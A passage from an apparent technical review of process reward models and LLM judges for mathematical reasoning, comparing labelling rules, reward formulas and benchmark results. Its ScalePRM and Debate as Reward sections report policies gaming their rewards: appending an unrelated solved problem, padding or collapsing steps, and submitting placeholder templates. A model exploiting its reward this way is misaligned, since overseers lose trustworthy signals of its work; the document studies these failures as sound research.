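In the second row, p falls from 0.94 to 0.68. Multiplied by 0.8, this drop gives a penalty of 0.20, slightly too small to cancel the value of 0.25. The stricter ratio rule rejects the chunk for halving the chance of success.

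The two relative rules are also more sensitive to random error, because each compares two noisy estimates. Suppose a chunk only restates the question and leaves the chance of success at 25%. If each estimate comes from its own 16 continuations, the ratio rule will label this chunk bad about 29% of the time, compared with 1% for the absolute rule. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a PRM trained to match such estimates exactly may overfit to this noise, and recommends treating each estimate as a count of successes out of a number of trials.

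### Why the labels had to be balanced

The judge receives the problem, the solution so far and one new chunk. It writes an analysis, then a verdict. Its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares four such judgments of the same chunk.

Under the absolute rule, 70.2% of the smaller policy's chunks were good, so a judge could be right 70.2% of the time by approving everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded good chunks until good and bad ones were equally common. Without this step, the judge became too lenient. With the ratio rule and the larger model, its accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 59% to 36% for solutions with wrong answers and rose from 63% to 73% for those with right answers.

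A second problem was that the judge quickly became overconfident. With only two possible verdicts, all four judgments of a chunk often agreed, which makes every advantage zero. Training stalled after about 200 steps until the team raised GRPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

### How well StepWiser finds errors

The table gives average ProcessBench scores for StepWiser and for classifiers trained on the same kinds of labels. The judge and policy always started from the same base model.

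| Labelling rule | Classifier, 1.5B | StepWiser, 1.5B | Classifier, 7B | StepWiser, 7B | StepWiser, 7B, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 27.2 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Value plus progress | 29.2 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |
| Ratio | 24.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |

StepWiser beats the classifier in every row, by up to 25 points. The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the larger classifiers, but they are still below 41. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the relative rules are consistently better than the absolute one. That holds for the larger judge, but for the smaller one the three rules are within 1.4 points of each other, and value plus progress scores lowest.

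Comparisons with other teams' judges are less exact because ProcessBench averages accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, whereas Xiong and colleagues describe averaging over solutions with wrong and right final answers. The two groupings differ most on Omni-MATH, where flawed solutions often reach the right answer. As a rough comparison, the score of 61.9 is above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels but well below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which came out seven months before the paper but is missing from its comparison.

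To find out where the gain comes from, the team removed one part of the method at a time, using the ratio rule.

| Version | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Verdict without written reasoning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Unbalanced labels | not tested | 47.9 |
| Steps split at blank lines | 31.0 | not tested |
| Imitating its own correct judgments, without reinforcement learning | 23.1 | not tested |
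| Classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |

For the small model, nearly all of the gain over the classifier comes from reinforcement learning, and written reasoning adds only about two points. For the larger model, the two contribute about equally, plausibly because a judge has to be reasonably good at mathematics before thinking longer helps it. Using chunks instead of steps separated by blank lines helped only the judges trained by reinforcement learning and made no difference to the classifiers.

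### Guiding a search and choosing training data

Xiong and colleagues used the judge in two ways. In the first, the policy writes a solution one chunk at a time. If the judge rejects a chunk, the policy deletes it and tries again, up to five times. With the ratio rule, average accuracy over MATH-500 and 1,000 held-out problems rose from 31.2% to 36.9% for the smaller policy and from 57.4% to 63.3% for the larger one. The best classifier reached 35.2% and 61.5%.

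The final solutions are about as long as before, but the search takes more compute than their length suggests. The smaller policy generated and discarded 885 tokens for every 596 it kept, and the judge also generated an analysis of each chunk. The paper doesn't compare the search with using the same compute to generate more solutions and take a majority vote.

The judge's second use is selecting training data. The larger policy generated several solutions per problem, and from those with right final answers, the team kept the one with the highest average chunk score from the judge. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting by final answer alone raised it to 60.9%, and selecting with the best classifier raised it to 61.9%. The judge's gain over selecting by final answer alone amounts to 14 more problems solved on MATH-500 and 15 more on the held-out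 set.

Neither use is the same as a dense reward. The paper's conclusion describes StepWiser as giving better rewards at training time, but the policy in this experiment only imitated finished solutions that had passed an answer check. No chunk received its own advantage. As with the OpenAI team's ranking experiment, the results provide little evidence about reward hacking. Running StepWiser inside GRPO would take a lot of compute, since it needs a separate call for every chunk.

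### What labels from continuations measure

StepWiser can judge a new solution without a reference answer, but creating its training labels requires one. Xiong and colleagues trained the judge only on problems whose answers their checker could verify. They also excluded problems that the policy solved in all 16 attempts or in none.

The labels also measure how useful a chunk is to a particular policy, not whether it is correct. The first row of the labelling table has the values assumed earlier for Solution B's wrong subtraction, "102 − 2 = 98", and all three rules label it good. StepWiser's prompt instructs the judge to check whether the chunk contains an explicit error, so a judge that correctly reports this one would get a reward of 0, and a judge that misses it would get 1.

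*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the CAPO team) measured how often this kind of label is wrong. They applied the absolute rule with eight continuations to steps that people had labelled for PRM800K. The labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models were no better; for example, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66%.

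A stronger model makes fewer mistakes after a correct step, but it also recovers better from a wrong one. *GenPRM* (2025) describes how continuations on hard problems often fail even though the step was right, and varies the number of continuations with the problem's difficulty. To address recovery, Xie and colleagues have a judge read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it succeeded by revising the step in question. If the policy reaches 50 from B's subtraction only by redoing the subtraction, every continuation would count as a failure and the step would correctly be labeled wrong. This check raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%, so most of the errors remained.

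Whether such noise matters depends partly on how the PRM learns from the labels. Zhang and colleagues at first found little difference between training on the share of successes and training on a yes-or-no label. After they removed solutions where a judge disagreed with the labels, training on yes-or-no labels worked much better.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

Training a judge takes less compute if it assesses every step but is rewarded only for its verdict on the whole solution. That verdict can be confirmed by checking the answer, so no continuations are needed. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge this way, updating it once for every three policy updates. Because the two are trained together, the judge keeps training on the policy's newest solutions.

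Unlike StepWiser, this judge does supply a dense reward. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if the judge approves it and −1/K if it doesn't. The summing rule from *DeepSeekMath* turns these rewards into a step advantage for each token, and the final advantage is

A = (1 − α)·A_outcome + α·A_step.

The weight of the step scores, α, starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training. The step scores therefore rarely outweigh the answer check. Even at α = 0.1, B's wrong subtraction gets +0.87 and C's correct one gets −0.93. The step scores mainly rank solutions with the same outcome, especially early in training.

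Joint training also had a balance problem. The policy got most answers wrong at first, so the judge soon learned to call every solution incorrect. Zha and colleagues fixed this by giving the rarer class more weight in the judge's updates. With four wrong solutions for every right one, a right solution counts twice as much as a wrong one.

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, averaged 46.1% over five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with an outcome reward. Some of these benchmarks are very small, and accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled by going from three problems solved to six. But accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 74.6% to 81.4%, and two other reinforcement-learning algorithms improved by similar amounts. The policy matched GRPO's 200-step accuracy after 60 steps, though the 60 steps don't include training the judge or generating its critiques.

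These gains are surprisingly large for a signal with a weight of at most 0.1. A smaller experiment suggests that the judge has to keep learning. Zha and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to join the last letters of a list of words, a task in which a program can check every step. When the policy and the judge both learned, the judge's step verdicts improved even though it received no direct reward for them. When the judge stayed fixed, its poor verdicts held the policy back for the first 20 training steps, and the policy finished below one trained with plain GRPO.

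The larger Tango judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that a judge learns more from step labels than from final verdicts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) qualifies that conclusion. Its judge, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, was also rewarded only for the final verdict, using 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. The judge's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, far above StepWiser's.

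The results seem to depend largely on the base model. When Fan and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model StepWiser's larger judge started from, its final verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect that it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without locating the error. Step labels may therefore still help weaker models, while a model that already checks its work step by step can do without them. Written reasoning was essential here too, as a 4-billion-parameter judge gained 13.9 points when it reasoned first but 0.7 when it gave only labels.

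Training made the reasoning judge better at finding errors but not much better at choosing solutions. When it picked from groups of eight, it chose a correct solution 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training. Fan and colleagues didn't use the judge to train a policy.

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added tools to the same kind of training. Its judge can run Python to check a calculation, and receives a reward of +1 or −1 for its verdict on the whole solution. When the judge picked one of 128 solutions per problem, its pick was correct on 79.0% of MATH-500, compared with 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although the PRM did better on the easier GSM8K. This judge, too, was used only to select solutions and help revise them.

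### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can earn the full reward for a correct verdict even when its reasoning is wrong. In one example from *RL Tango*, the problem asks for how many integers n a certain expression in log n is a real number. The right answer is 901, and the policy answered 1000. The policy validly divided the possible values of log n into intervals, but the judge confused n with log n and rejected this step because no integer lies between 0 and 1. The judge's overall verdict, "incorrect", was still right, so training would reinforce its whole critique, and the policy would lose reward for a valid step.

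*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a judge of written proofs. Proofs often have no final answer to check, so mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The judge lists the faults it finds, then gives a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

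That reward depends only on the score, so the judge could invent faults in a bad proof without losing reward. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded a set of the judge's critiques, and the team trained a second model to decide whether the faults in a critique are real and justify the score. The team multiplies the judge's reward by this model's rating, so a correct score backed by invented faults receives little or no reward.

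The average rating of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same second model supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the rise could reflect critiques that suit that model. A new round of expert grading would have been a stronger test.

The policy then trained with GRPO on the judge's scores, which serve as a response-level reward. The policy also has to assess its own proof, because Shao and colleagues had noticed that it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws. The reward, for a response in the right format, is

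R = 0.76·(proof score) + 0.24·(accuracy of the self-assessment).

The accuracy term includes the check on whether the reported faults are real. A perfect proof that the policy correctly rates as perfect earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy admits the faults and explains them well, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new labels. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by sampling many critiques of each proof and checking every reported fault several times. A proof got a low score only if enough critiques with confirmed faults agreed on that score, and a perfect score of 1 if no critique found a confirmed fault. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It doesn't require known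 answers, but if every critique misses an error, the flawed proof can enter the training data with a perfect score.

With a large search at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, and ran for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the competition proofs, which makes these results more convincing than the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, which DeepSeek's own judge graded. The paper doesn't report results for a policy trained without the second check, so it is unclear how much the check contributed to the competition results.

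## ScalePRM: four reward formulas and how each was exploited

Most of the methods so far used known answers at some stage. StepWiser needed them to label its training data, RL Tango to reward its judge, and PURE to delay its collapse. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, December 2025), whose method was later renamed ScalePRM, used them neither to train its judge nor to reward the policy. The judge learned from unverified labels, and its verdicts replaced the answer check in GRPO. The paper tested four reward formulas with the same judge and the same policy, and the policy learned to exploit each of them.

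### Labels by vote

The team took 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer, for a total of about a million checks. In each check, it marked every step correct or incorrect, with reasons, and ended with a verdict on the final answer.

Each step's label is the majority of its 16 marks. To give the judge a written analysis to imitate, the team picks one at random from the checks whose marks match the majority on every step. Suppose 11 of 16 checks mark Solution B's "102 − 2 = 98" as wrong, and nearly all mark its other two steps as correct. The labels are then 1, 0, 1, and the judge learns from one of the checks that gave exactly those marks. If most of the checks make the same mistake, the label is wrong and the judge learns the mistake.

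Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 of these analyses. One version of the judge gives only its marks and a verdict, and the other writes its reasons before each mark. The table shows their ProcessBench scores for different labeling methods.

| Source of the labels | Marks only | Marks with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then a critique and a revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
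| Majority on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Checker shown the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Without this training, the same 14-billion-parameter model scores 52.2 when prompted as a judge. Most of the marks-only judge's gain therefore comes from imitating a larger and newer checker, and voting on the steps adds another 3.6 points. The resulting score is higher than GPT-4o's 61.9 but lower than the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is half the size and is missing from the paper's comparison.

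### What the reference answer does to a checker

Surprisingly, labels made without reference answers beat labels made with them, partly because the reference answer biases the checker. A checker given the right answer can compare it with the solution's last line and let the result influence how it judges the steps. Solution B ends with 50, the correct answer, so the checker may excuse its wrong subtraction. Solution C ends with 40, and a checker looking for the cause may find fault with its two good steps. The step labels then become more like outcome labels, which an answer check already provides.

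Using the reference still helps on balance. It raised the scores from 63.9 to 66.4 and from 59.8 to 63.2, compared with a single check made without it. The claim that ScalePRM's labels surpass ground-truth supervision rests on a comparison between 16 checks made without the reference and what appears to be one check made with it, and the margin is 1.1 points for the marks-only judge. A vote among 16 checks made with the reference would be a fairer comparison.

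Giving the judge a reference can do more damage when the judge supplies the reward directly. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy was trained to propose research ideas, and the judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit a template with placeholder text where the idea should be. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full reward for the match. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh. The team noticed the problem only by reading samples that had earned full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge.

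### The four formulas

In ScalePRM, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. Let y be its final verdict on the answer, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and let k be how many of the n steps it approves. All four rewards start from y.

The simplest is the verdict alone:

r = y.

Rahman and colleagues call this reward process-aware, because the judge assesses every step before it writes the verdict. But the formula uses no step scores, and every token of the solution gets the same advantage. If the judge is right about all four example solutions, the reward is identical to an outcome reward.

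The second formula adds the share of approved steps:

r = 0.4·(k/n) + 0.6·y.

This gives A 1.00, B 0.87, C 0.27 and D 0. It is still a response-level reward, so B's mistake shares in B's credit.

The third formula, selective advantage, starts from the verdict-only advantage. A step keeps its solution's positive advantage only if the judge approved the step, and keeps a negative one only if the judge rejected the step. All other steps get an advantage of zero.

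The fourth, the global step reward, borrows RL Tango's step advantage, which sums the normalised scores of +1/n or −1/n from a token's own step to the end. The final advantage is

A = 0.8·A_verdict + 0.2·A_step.

Unlike RL Tango, ScalePRM uses the judge for both terms and keeps the weights fixed.

| Solution | Verdict only | Share of steps added | Selective advantage | Global step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
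| A | +1 on every step | +1.13 on every step | +1, +1, +1 | +1.31, +1.14, +0.97 |
| B | +1 on every step | +0.81 on every step | +1, 0, +1 | +0.90, +0.73, +0.97 |
| C | −1 on every step | −0.64 on every step | 0, 0, −1 | −0.70, −0.87, −1.04 |
| D | −1 on every step | −1.29 on every step | −1, −1, −1 | −1.51, −1.27, −1.04 |

Selective advantage looks best here because it is the only one of the four that neither reinforces B's wrong subtraction nor penalises C's good set-up. After "17 × 6 = 102", the correct subtraction gets +1 in A and 0 in C, while the wrong one gets 0 in B, so the group overall favours the correct one. CAPO, with its usual penalty, favoured neither.

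But selective advantage can only remove credit. In a group of just C and D, both verdicts are "no", so every verdict-only advantage is zero, and so is every selective advantage. The second formula would give C +1 and D −1 on every step, including C's mistake. The global step reward would give C's steps +0.42, +0.14 and −0.14, which is a weak signal but in the right direction. So although selective advantage looks best on mixed groups, it provides no signal on problems the policy always fails, where step scores could help most.

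### Results without known answers

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The team first fine-tuned it on 113,000 problems with solutions written by a 72-billion-parameter model, mainly so that it would put each step between tags the judge could read. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 solutions for each. The table compares the verdict-only reward from each version of the judge with an ordinary outcome reward.

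| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Olympiad-Bench | Minerva-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 79.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Outcome reward | 83.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| Judge, marks only | 82.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 62.5 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| Judge, marks with reasons | 85.4 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 42.7 | 40.1 | 47.4 |

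The policy trained with the judge that writes its reasons scored higher than the one trained with the outcome reward on all six benchmarks. The difference on each AIME was one problem, but the lead held when each policy answered every question 16 times, with an average of 45.2 against 41.4 for the outcome reward. The policy trained with the marks-only judge averaged 40.3 in that test, below the outcome reward.

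The judge with the lower ProcessBench score (65.7 against 67.5) trained the better policy. Finding the first error in a fixed set of solutions is evidently not the same skill as supplying a good reward. The 67.5 and the 47.4 describe different models, which is easy to miss because the paper's abstract puts them close together.

If every verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, the verdict-only reward would be the same as the outcome reward. Its gain over the outcome reward must therefore come from cases where the two differ, or from some other difference between the runs. The judge may reject right answers reached by faulty reasoning. If it said "no" to B because of the wrong subtraction, A would get +1.73 and the other three −0.58, and training would favour sound solutions more sharply than an answer check can. The judge's reward also required a valid format, which the outcome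 reward as defined in the paper did not. Counting how often the verdict differed from the answer check during training, and on which solutions, would help to decide between these explanations.

Rahman and colleagues credit the step marks, which come before the final verdict in the judge's text and so can influence it. They tested this with a third judge that had learned to give only a verdict. Averaged over MATH-500 and the two AIMEs, the policy trained with this judge scored 33.5, compared with 34.0 for the marks-only judge and 41.1 for the reasoning judge. Since marking the steps added half a point and writing out reasons added about seven more, the test is better evidence for having a judge reason before giving a verdict than for scoring steps.

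With the reasoning judge, selective advantage scored highest of the four formulas on the same three benchmarks, at 44.0. The global step reward reached 41.2, using only the verdict reached 41.1, and adding the share of approved steps did worst. The outcome reward, by comparison, reached 38.

These three-benchmark figures don't match the main results. In the table above, the verdict-only policy averages 45.1 on MATH-500 and the two AIMEs, not 41.1, and the outcome-reward policy averages 42.4, not 38. Different checkpoints may explain this. But 45.1 is higher than the 44.0 for selective advantage, which is supposed to be the best of the four. Its 2.9-point lead over the verdict-only policy is smaller than the 4-point gap between the two reported averages for that policy, and equals fewer than three AIME problems.

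### Random rewards and rewards for agreement

Policies from the Qwen family need an extra control. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that some earlier experiments found random or even incorrect rewards worked about as well as true ones. In the ScalePRM experiments, rewarding each solution by coin flip left accuracy on the three benchmarks at its starting value of 29.7%, so the judge's verdicts must carry real information.

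The team also tried rewarding agreement directly, without the judge. A solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 16. This works well in the four-solution group, where two of the final answers are 50 and the others are 40 and 47. On a harder problem, the most common answer may be wrong, and training then makes it even more common. A policy that gives the same wrong answer every time earns full reward. Accuracy followed the outcome reward at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to repeat the same wrong answer.

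ScalePRM's labels also come from a vote, but the votes are on another model's solutions, and the team finished counting them before the policy's training began. The policy therefore can't change the result by conforming. It can still exploit the reward by looking for solutions that the finished judge scores too highly, though this is slower.

Rewarding agreement sometimes helps. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tried it on several models, and found improvement only in those specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science problems gained for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged. The ScalePRM policy collapsed even though it was a mathematics model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that rewarding a policy's confidence in its own text did worse, causing collapse in every setting they tried. In ScalePRM, the same reward produced confident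 wrong answers.

### Appending a solved problem

The first exploit appeared when the reward was the bare verdict, r = y. One problem asked how many minutes a woman's walk takes at a certain speed. The right answer is 204, but the policy set up the equations, found a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour and gave 2.5 as its answer. Unprompted, it then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and repeated the calculation. The judge gave the response a reward of 1.

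The judge is asked last whether "the answer" is correct, but the formula doesn't tie that answer to the original problem. With both judges that mark steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the judge that gives only a verdict, training went smoothly until about training step 400, then broke down suddenly. Accuracy on MATH-500 and both AIMEs fell to near zero in all three cases, so marking the steps didn't prevent the exploit.

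The countermeasure is a format check by a program. The full formula is

r = [valid format]·y,

where the bracket is 1 if the response has exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer, and 0 otherwise. All the results in the previous sections use it. The check closes the route the policy found, but it doesn't cure the judge. A policy could still switch to an easier problem halfway through its steps and box that problem's answer, which would pass. Rahman and colleagues report stable training with the check in place, so the policy apparently didn't find this in the time it had.

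The researchers recognised the exploit because they had the true answers and could see accuracy fall to zero as the reward approached 1. They say they want to train policies in fields such as creative writing and planning, where nobody has such answers. There, a reward of 1.0 after 100 steps would look like success until someone read the responses. They ran all their experiments in mathematics, and defend this choice because it let them compare results with known answers.

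### Splitting solutions into more steps

The second exploit, step inflation, comes from the term k/n. If one step out of three is rejected, k/n is 0.67. If the policy splits the other two steps into eighteen harmless ones, k/n rises to 0.95, although the reasoning is no better. For C, this raises the reward from 0.27 to 0.38.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so splitting a solution into more steps can have a large effect even when it barely changes the reward. The share of approved steps is worth at most 0.4 and the verdict 0.6, so splitting cannot lift a solution judged wrong above one judged right. But suppose every verdict in a group is "yes", half the solutions have 18 of 19 steps approved, and the other half have 38 of 39. Their rewards are 0.979 and 0.990. After normalisation, the longer solutions get +1 and the shorter ones −1, the same as if the longer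 ones had been judged right and the shorter ones wrong. Such groups become more common as the policy succeeds more often.

During training, reward and number of steps rose together. At training step 80, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, reaching the correct answer of 70. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer to the same problem. The later solution begins with the statement that "we need to understand the problem and the notation used", then has a separate step for each number it is about to convert.

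Summed step scores, as in DeepSeekMath, also reward padding, because each approved step adds to the total. The formula here averages the scores instead, so padding a flawless solution gains nothing, but adding approved steps to a flawed one still raises its reward by diluting the mistake.

Selective advantage led to the same inflation, and its step count grew even more. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge struggles with very long solutions and rejects few of their steps, so most steps keep their advantage and the selection stops working. This holds for solutions with a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, approved steps lose their penalty, so a lenient judge removes most of it, which is probably worse. With three equal steps, C's average advantage is −0.33. If its one rejected step were among 30, the average would be −0.03. A solution judged right keeps nearly its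 full +1 at any length, so writing longer solutions reduces the penalty for failure and barely changes the reward for success.

Roberts reports a related failure outside competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, PRM rewards gave the policy an incentive to write particularly long and plausible chains of reasoning that didn't lead to the right answer.

### Collapsing a solution into one step

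The global step reward had the opposite effect. After some training, the policy put its whole solution into a single step because the formula divides by n. *RL Tango* introduced this division to remove the bias toward a particular number of steps, and it does so for the total reward, which is 1 for a flawless solution however many steps it has. But each token receives only the rewards from its own step onward, so tokens in the last step of a flawless three-step solution get a third of the total, while every token in a one-step solution gets all of it.

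The group comparison adds to this because it subtracts the mean step reward once for every step. Suppose a copy of A written as a single step replaces B in the group of four. Before the weight of 0.2 is applied, A's step advantages are +1.41, +0.94 and +0.47, which average +0.94. The one-step copy contains the same reasoning but gets +2.03 throughout. PURE's policy had learned to write everything as one step for much the same reason.

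A failed solution written as a single step could still receive the full step reward, although one error should have turned its +1 into −1. The judge divided a long step into parts and marked each of them, and the first mark was usually read as the score for the whole step. The first part of a solution is usually sound. Rejecting a step if the judge rejected any part of it would have removed this loophole, though not the advantage of the one-step copy of A.

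RL Tango's policy may not have collapsed in this way, because its reward depended mostly on the true answer and the weight of the step term faded during training. In ScalePRM the weight stayed fixed, and when all the verdicts in a group agreed, only the step term provided a learning signal.

### Penalties on steps and larger units

Rahman and colleagues say both of these exploits happen when there are no "step penalties" to prevent them, but they don't give the penalty's formula or size. It can't be the same for every reward, since selective advantage needs a penalty for too many steps and the global step reward needs one for too few. The score of 44.0 for selective advantage presumably depends on such a penalty, so it is hard to reproduce without those details.

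Another approach is to stop the policy from choosing the steps. In all of these formulas, the policy sets where each step begins and ends by placing the tags, and the reward depends on the number of steps. Singh and colleagues avoid this by using fixed token positions, described in the first section, but these cut through arguments. *Smarter Not Harder* instead rewards whole thoughts, which are longer than single steps, and adjusts the reward to the difficulty of the problem. Its stated reasons include that judges that write out their reasoning are vulnerable to reward hacking, and that step rewards tend to suppress exploration.

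Only the first formula, with the format check, needs no penalty. It provides no step-level credit, and the model can't learn from groups in which every verdict is the same. It also produced the highest average in the paper, 47.4.

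## The Stanford DLRR project: step scores with and without the final answer

ScalePRM's rewards did not use the known answers, and its policy learned to exploit every one of those rewards. An obvious remedy is to combine the step scores with an answer check. Dense Language Rewards for Reasoning (DLRR), a Stanford course project, compared an outcome reward with four dense rewards, two of which include the answer check. Its footer is dated 2025, but it cites papers from 2026, so it is probably more recent. The experiments are small, and larger studies of the same idea give better evidence, but DLRR's formulas are simple enough that one can work out exactly what each adds to the outcome reward.

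### Scores for correctness and confidence

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model that the students prompted but didn't train. It reads the last five steps of a solution and gives each step two scores. The first, correctness (c), is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much the step contributes to the correct solution. This definition mixes the two meanings of a step score, since a step can be true without contributing to the solution. The second, calibration (k), is 0.1 for justified certainty, −0.2 for a confident mistake and 0 otherwise.

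The full step score is the weighted mean

S = Σ w·(c + k) / Σ w,

where w is 2 for the last step and 1 for the others. S can range from −0.2 to 1.1. When five steps count, the last one has a third of the weight.

The five-step limit lets the policy raise its score by adding steps to a solution with an early mistake. Suppose a five-step solution has a mistake in its second step and the judge approves the rest. Its mean correctness is 5/6, or 0.83. If the policy adds two harmless closing remarks, the judge reads only steps 3 to 7, and the mean rises to 1.

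### The four dense rewards

The first dense reward is S itself. The second drops calibration and averages only the correctness scores:

R = Σ w·c / Σ w.

The third mixes S evenly with the outcome reward a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = ½·S + ½·a.

The fourth, the conditional mix, counts the step score only if the answer is right:

R = ½·a·S + ½·a.

The table applies them to the four solutions from the first section. For the full score, correct steps get +0.1 and wrong ones −0.2, assuming the solutions state every step with confidence. The table sets calibration to zero in the two mixes to keep the numbers simple.

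| Solution | Outcome reward | Full score | Correctness only | Even mix | Conditional mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four are response-level rewards. They differ more when the judge makes a mistake. If the judge overlooks C's last error, C's correctness score rises to 1, and C outscores B even though only B has the right answer. C would get only 0.5 under the even mix, less than B's 0.875, and 0 under the conditional mix.

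### What two solutions per problem imply

DLRR samples only two solutions per problem. With two solutions, the GRPO formula gives +1 to the one with the higher reward and −1 to the other, however small the difference. Only the order matters, so there are three cases.

| Pair | Outcome reward | Correctness only | Even mix | Conditional mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both right | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
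| B and C, one right | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| C and D, both wrong | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The even mix can rank a wrong answer above a right one only if the wrong solution's step score is more than 1 higher. Since S spans only 1.3, the judge would have to score the wrong solution near the top of the range and the right one near the bottom. The even mix therefore differs from the outcome reward almost only on pairs that the outcome reward leaves tied. The conditional mix differs on fewer pairs because it also leaves two wrong answers tied.

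The students subtracted 0.3 from the reward for solutions of more than 900 words, which makes it more likely that a wrong solution outscores a right one. A long right solution can get a lower reward than a short wrong one whose step score is just over 0.4 higher.

For the same reason, the weight of the step score hardly matters. Without the length penalty, no weight between 0 and 0.43 would rank a wrong answer above a right one, and any weight in that range would give nearly every pair the same advantages as a weight of ½. A small weight therefore wouldn't reduce the harm from the judge's mistakes on tied pairs. If two right solutions differ only because one states a correct step tentatively, the tentative one gets an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong answer paired with a right one.

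How often ties occur depends on how hard the problems are. The outcome reward reached accuracies of 0.74 and 0.52 on DLRR's two test sets. If the policy solved every problem with probability 0.74, both solutions would be right in 55% of pairs and both wrong in 7%. With a probability of 0.52, the shares would be 27% and 23%. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes ties more common. So the even and conditional mixes should behave almost identically on easy problems and differ on hard ones.

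### Results from 100 test problems

The students trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school problems and on the two hardest levels of MATH. They didn't test every reward on both.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH, levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 74% | 52% |
| Full step score | 65% | not tested |
| Correctness only | 58% | not tested |
| Even mix | 81% | 50% |
| Conditional mix | not tested | 59% |

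These results fit the analysis of pairs. The even mix helped on GSM8K, where both solutions in most tied pairs are probably right. It did not help on the harder problems, where the judge must often rank two wrong solutions. Dropping the pairs with two wrong solutions raised accuracy by 9 points.

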